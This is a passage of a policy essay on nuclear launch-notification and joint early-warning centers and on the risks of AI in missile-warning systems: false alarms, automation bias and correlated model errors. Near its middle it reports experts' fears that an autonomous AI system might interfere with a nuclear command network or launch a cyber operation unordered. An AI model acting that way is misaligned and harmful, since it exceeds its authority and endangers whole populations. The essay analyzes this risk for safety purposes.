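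### The channels that kept working

Throughout these years the two countries continued to notify each other of their missile tests under an agreement reached in Moscow on 31 May 1988. The text, published by the U.S. State Department, requires each country to give at least 24 hours' notice of any ICBM or SLBM launch, including the planned date, launch area and impact area. For a submarine launch, the country need only name the sea or the quarter of the ocean, which avoids revealing the submarine's exact position.

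Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow exchange the notices. The American center opened on 1 April 1988 with a direct link to the Soviet defense ministry, according to the U.S. State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)*. Its staff work in three eight-hour shifts, and a Russian speaker must always be on duty, according to the department's *NRRC Watch Center*.

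This arrangement avoided most of the problems that stopped the JDEC. Each country runs its own center on its own soil with its own staff, so nobody has to import equipment or exempt foreign builders from lawsuits. Each country announces only its own plans, which reveals nothing about how well its satellites can detect someone else's missiles. The negotiators also moved launch notices from the talks on a larger arms treaty into a separate agreement with no end date, so the agreement could outlast the treaties that followed. Alberque and colleagues similarly conclude that modest, clearly defined notification agreements have lasted where broad, intrusive systems have failed.

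The notices do less than the JDEC would have done. Moscow can use them to identify a missile rising from California as a test. But they are little help when a Russian screen shows an unannounced launch, because neither a real attack nor a computer fault would come with a notice.

The exchange appears to have survived the end of New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, which expired on 5 February 2026. The State Department said in April 2025 that the 1988 agreement would remain in force independently of the treaty. In 2023, after it had stopped implementing New START, Russia said it was still sending notices, and in November 2024 it warned Washington before firing its Oreshnik missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. There is less evidence for the months since the treaty expired. Alberque and colleagues infer that both countries are complying from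 the fact that neither has accused the other of stopping.

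## Using the model against false alarms from AI systems

Writers on AI seem to have made no use of the Y2K center. A search found no work on AI that names it or the JDEC, though it could easily have missed a passing mention in a long report. The most likely exception was *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report by former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Danzig argues that complex technologies such as AI will cause accidents, and that the United States must help its opponents avoid them too. He recommends "agreed reporting systems" and "shared controls", which would fit a joint watch room well, but his executive summary names neither center.

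Most proposals to revive data exchange are not about AI. The National Academy of Sciences recommended a center based on the JDEC to help with missile defense. In *Missile Defense, The Future of Arms Control, and the Three-Body Problem* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), David Heiner proposes exchange centers with Russia and China but mentions AI only in passing, mainly as a way to track mobile missiles.

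Specialists in AI have proposed other measures for similar reasons. In *Mending the "Broken Arrow"*, Kahn (2022) called for the five major nuclear powers to declare jointly that people would keep control of nuclear weapons, and did not mention either center. Lawfare published a proposal for a US–Chinese hotline for AI incidents that cited the 1963 Washington–Moscow hotline as its precedent. In late 2026, Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) announced a project to find measures on AI and nuclear weapons that Beijing and Washington might both accept.

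AI researchers have probably neglected this model because it has no results they could cite. The Colorado crews never had a false alarm to resolve, and the Moscow center never opened.

### How AI could prevent a false alarm or cause one

Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026) notes that early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, and that AI could improve how they process and verify the information. Schwartz and Horowitz's *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) sets out the optimists' case that AI could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks because it can analyze huge amounts of data quickly. In 1983, sunlight on clouds triggered a false alarm from a Soviet satellite. AI should be good at catching this kind of error because satellites constantly record such reflections, which would give developers plenty of examples.

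No country has ever fired nuclear missiles at another, so developers would have to train a warning model on missile tests, space launches and simulations. Paul Scharre of CNAS told Breaking Defense (2025) that AI systems are "effectively blind" in situations outside their training data, and that a nuclear crisis is exactly where he would expect one to fail. General-purpose models have become much better at unfamiliar problems since he said this in January 2025, but an air force can't infer from this how a warning model would perform in a crisis.

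It would not learn much from testing either. Around 1980, American command centers conferred on at least 1,500 possible missile events a year. An AI model that assessed that many and wrongly reported an attack once in every 10,000 would raise a false alarm about every seven years. If a model makes no errors in *n* independent trials, testers can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that the rate was under 1 in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 events without a mistake, or 20 years of data, nearly all of it from peacetime.

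Scharre thinks a good peacetime record could be dangerous, because operators might stop questioning the system before the crisis in which it fails. Research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it, supports him. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a comparison of West Point cadets with the general public, cites an earlier review that found people make this mistake more often when automation is consistently accurate than when its quality varies. The paper adds that AI errors are often plausible but false answers rather than obvious failures. It also warns that rejecting good advice because it came from a machine can be just as harmful.

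Even an obvious error can be hard to overrule. On 3 June 1980, a faulty 47-cent chip caused screens at American command centers to show 2 incoming missiles, then 200, and later 2,020. Officers could see that the satellites and radars had detected nothing, but within minutes bomber crews were in their aircraft with the engines running, and the alert lasted 33 minutes. If the screens had shown a detailed AI assessment instead of erratic numbers, the officers would have had less reason to doubt the warning.

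Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) suggests that using AI in early warning might also give leaders more time to decide, which could greatly reduce the risk of escalation by mistake. But commanders may use faster analysis to act faster. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told senators in March 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making", while keeping AI subordinate to people.

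In his testimony *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. He worried more about the intelligence and surveillance systems around them, where an error in one model could spread through several others and leaders might not know that AI had shaped the assessment in front of them.

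An AI system could also cause a false alarm without affecting a missile-warning display. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, Reuters, 2026) describes American and Chinese experts' fears that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network or start a military cyber operation. The other government could have minutes to decide whether someone had ordered an attack. The experts' proposals include putting nuclear systems off limits and setting up a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI, The Jerusalem Post reported in *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*.

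### Human control and Chinese early warning

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* describes more than a year of negotiation over the statement, with Chinese officials skeptical of American proposals and Russia opposed to similar language elsewhere. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* traces the groundwork to five years of unofficial talks between Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing.

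The statement is not binding, and it covers only the decision to launch. A president who personally decides to launch based on a false AI assessment would still comply with it. Kahn had wanted a commitment that also kept people involved in early warning. In 1980, people were in control throughout, and false data still led to an alert.

China's position matters because the Pentagon now believes that China, too, can detect an incoming attack and launch before the first warhead explodes. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, examined how Chinese military researchers propose to avoid false alarms. Most of the specific proposals they found were technical, such as combining several radar scans before reporting a target or identifying what causes false readings in infrared satellites. They found few political or procedural safeguards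 that would slow a response. They also cite an earlier analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, which found that the writers worried mainly about missing a real attack.

Richter and Tom infer from this that the Chinese military prefers technical fixes. Published research is indirect evidence of how a secret system works, and they admit they cannot be confident about Chinese launch rules. Chinese writers have also raised other concerns. A 2021 article in the military's newspaper used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation.

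Their more specific worry is data fusion. Chinese researchers are using machine learning to combine readings from many sensors into a single assessment, which can be faster and more accurate than relying on each sensor separately. But the usual safeguard against false alarms is that satellites and radars must each detect an attack. Officers who see only a combined assessment with a high confidence score may no longer be able to tell whether both satellites and radars detected one.

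### Proposals for exchanging data with China

Heiner's plan would start with the United States and Russia and bring China in later. The centers would share launch data in real time. They would also support a broader arms reduction effort, in which the three countries would deploy limited missile defenses only as they cut their offensive weapons, and would use the centers to check each other's interceptor tests. Filters would protect sensitive details.

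China has resisted such transparency. Heiner explains that Beijing sees Western proposals as attempts to probe its capabilities and limit its rise, and that secrecy helps a country with a smaller arsenal. AI may have strengthened that view. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies, in which military researchers feared that American AI could help locate and strike the country's missiles.

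Heiner answers that China would gain from American and Russian cuts, and could join after seeing them. But this makes the exchange depend on an agreement about missile defense, the issue that helped to stop the JDEC. A center that only identified launches would probably be easier to set up.

Hayes (2026), in *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 Missile EW and NC3*, more modestly suggests that nuclear states share their early-warning procedures as a minimum starting point. Beijing would learn how American officers handle a suspected error without learning what any satellite can detect. The United States and China could discuss this in the dialogue on AI that, according to China Daily, they agreed in May 2026 to hold. The Center for American Progress urged officials to use a meeting planned for that September to discuss the loss of human control over advanced AI.

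### Does shared data make a mistaken launch less likely?

The best-known figure in favor of sharing comes from Bruce Blair, who found that the American and Russian systems did 20 to 70 percent better together. In his simulations, countries from the Middle East to Europe fired missiles at various targets, and the researchers compared what each system detected alone with what the two detected together. Blair told The Christian Science Monitor that combining American satellites with seven Russian radars, which stretched from the Baltics to Azerbaijan, would put more sensors on the threat.

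This is evidence about detecting real missiles, mainly those of third countries. It doesn't show that shared data would reduce false alarms, and the effect depends on how officers combine the reports. Take two independent systems that each detect 70 percent of launches and each have a 1 percent chance of a false report on a given night:

| Rule for reporting a launch | Real launches detected | Chance of a false report |
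|---|---|---|
| Either system alone | 70% | 1% |
| At least one of the two reports it | 91% | about 2% |
| Both report it | 49% | 0.01% |

The second rule improves detection by 30 percent, which is within Blair's range, but nearly doubles the false reports. A center meant to prevent a mistaken launch would need something closer to the third rule, which misses half the real ones. Officers would weigh the reports rather than apply a fixed rule, but they would face the same trade-off.

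Podvig argued in 2006 that real-time data exchange was as likely to cause an accident as to prevent one. Warning and command systems are already complex, and nobody can predict how new links will interact with the existing parts. His example is a sensor that one country places beside the other's missile silos to confirm that nothing has launched. In a crisis, silence from that sensor might suggest that someone had tampered with it. Similarly, if one country detects an attack that the other does not report, the mismatch could cause alarm, although the purpose of the exchange is to resolve such cases.

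He also worried that American officers might believe a false alarm because they regarded their system as reliable. Russian officers had learned to doubt their failing system, which made them less likely to act on one. A better system could therefore be more dangerous. In a hypothetical example, a poor system produces four false alarms in 20 years, and leaders have a 1 in 1,000 chance of acting on each, so the risk of a mistaken launch is 1 in 5,000 a year. A better system produces only one in 20 years, but leaders trust it enough to have a 1 in 100 chance of acting on it, so the risk is 1 in 2,000 a year.

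Podvig thought a sudden repair of the Russian system would be especially risky, because officers would have no time to learn how much to trust it. The argument applies at least as well to a military that adds an AI model to its warning system in one step, though Podvig was not writing about AI.

Podvig's alternative was to keep missiles off alert most of the time, so that nobody could launch them immediately after a false alarm. Earlier proposals required each country to verify the other's changes, which could set off a race to restore alert levels in a crisis. Podvig proposed that each country take its missiles off alert secretly, without any agreement. He saw little added danger of a surprise attack, because an attacker could never be sure that the other side's missiles were off alert at a given moment. Bombers were already off alert, and he counted submarines on patrol as off alert too,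 so the change would mainly affect land-based missiles.

No published reply addressed directly to Podvig is known, but he answered several objections himself. One was that better warning would steady leaders in a crisis. He replied that they might take more risks if they believed they could manage a crisis. Another was that leaders would disbelieve an alarm in peacetime. He replied that relations can worsen quickly and that the alarm itself could change how leaders see those relations.

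Two difficulties remain, both inferred from his own argument. Countries would be most likely to return their missiles to alert during a confrontation, when he thinks a false alarm is most dangerous. And because the measure is secret, neither country would know that the other had reduced the risk, so neither could relax its own posture in response. His warning about new links applies less to the Colorado center, because information reached Moscow by telephone and nothing flowed automatically from the American displays into Russian computers. If a future center fed foreign data straight into an AI model, an error could spread as Shanahan fears.

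### From date faults to AI faults

None of these works compares Y2K faults with AI faults. The comparison below is therefore an inference, except where it names a source.

Everyone knew when the Y2K bug would take effect, and engineers could test for it by setting a clock forward. An AI model can fail on any day, and is most likely to fail in conditions nobody has tested. The 17-day watch therefore suits AI poorly, and a permanent center like the JDEC would suit it better, although no deadline forces governments to open one. A temporary watch might still make sense when a country switches on a new AI warning system, because officers know least then about how far to trust it, but the country would have to be willing to announce the date.

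AI faults would also look different from Y2K faults. The Federation of American Scientists, like Warner, thought a date fault was much more likely to prevent a launch than to cause one. Government Executive's *Y2K Clock is Ticking* (1999) does describe how a date that briefly read zero could cause a system to report a high probability of attack. But officials most expected a blank or frozen screen, which would at least prompt a telephone call. By contrast, an officer who sees a plausible AI warning may not think to ask for a second opinion, so a joint center would need a rule that officers call before acting on any warning.

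The call is useful only if the other country's system is unlikely to make the same mistake. In 1999 that was a safe assumption, because a date fault in a Russian computer could not make an American satellite detect a missile. AI could make that assumption less safe. Suppose each country's system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false report on a given night. If the errors are independent, both systems will be wrong on one night in a million. If the two countries trained their models on similar simulations, and one errs in a tenth of the cases where the other does, the figure rises to one night in 10,000.

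The remedy would be to exchange satellite and radar reports separately, before any model combines them. The JDEC agreement would not have done this, since its reports did not identify the sensor. Richter and Tom point to a related safeguard within a single country, in which a separate algorithm assesses the data from each type of sensor.

A joint center also depends on having something physical to check, such as a missile launch, which satellites can detect by its exhaust. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, observe that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that outside experts can confirm, and that nothing comparable exists for harmful behavior by AI systems. By extension, another country's radar can contradict a model's report of 200 missiles in flight, but not a model's forecast, based on troop movements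 and intercepted messages, that an enemy will attack tomorrow. A display showing no launches would be consistent with that forecast, and the accused government's denial would be worth little.

The victim of a cyber operation by an AI system also knows already that the operation happened and needs to find out whether anyone ordered it. Officers at a missile display could not answer that, so the 1963 hotline is a better model for such incidents than the Y2K center.

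Three countries form three pairs that could misread each other, and all nine nuclear-armed states form 36. Each new member would also make the others more cautious about sharing, since data that Washington was willing to show Moscow might reveal too much to Beijing. But a third country could make the data easier to trust. If Chinese officers suspected that the United States was hiding an attack behind an empty display, they could compare it with a Russian display, which the United States could not falsify without Russia's help.
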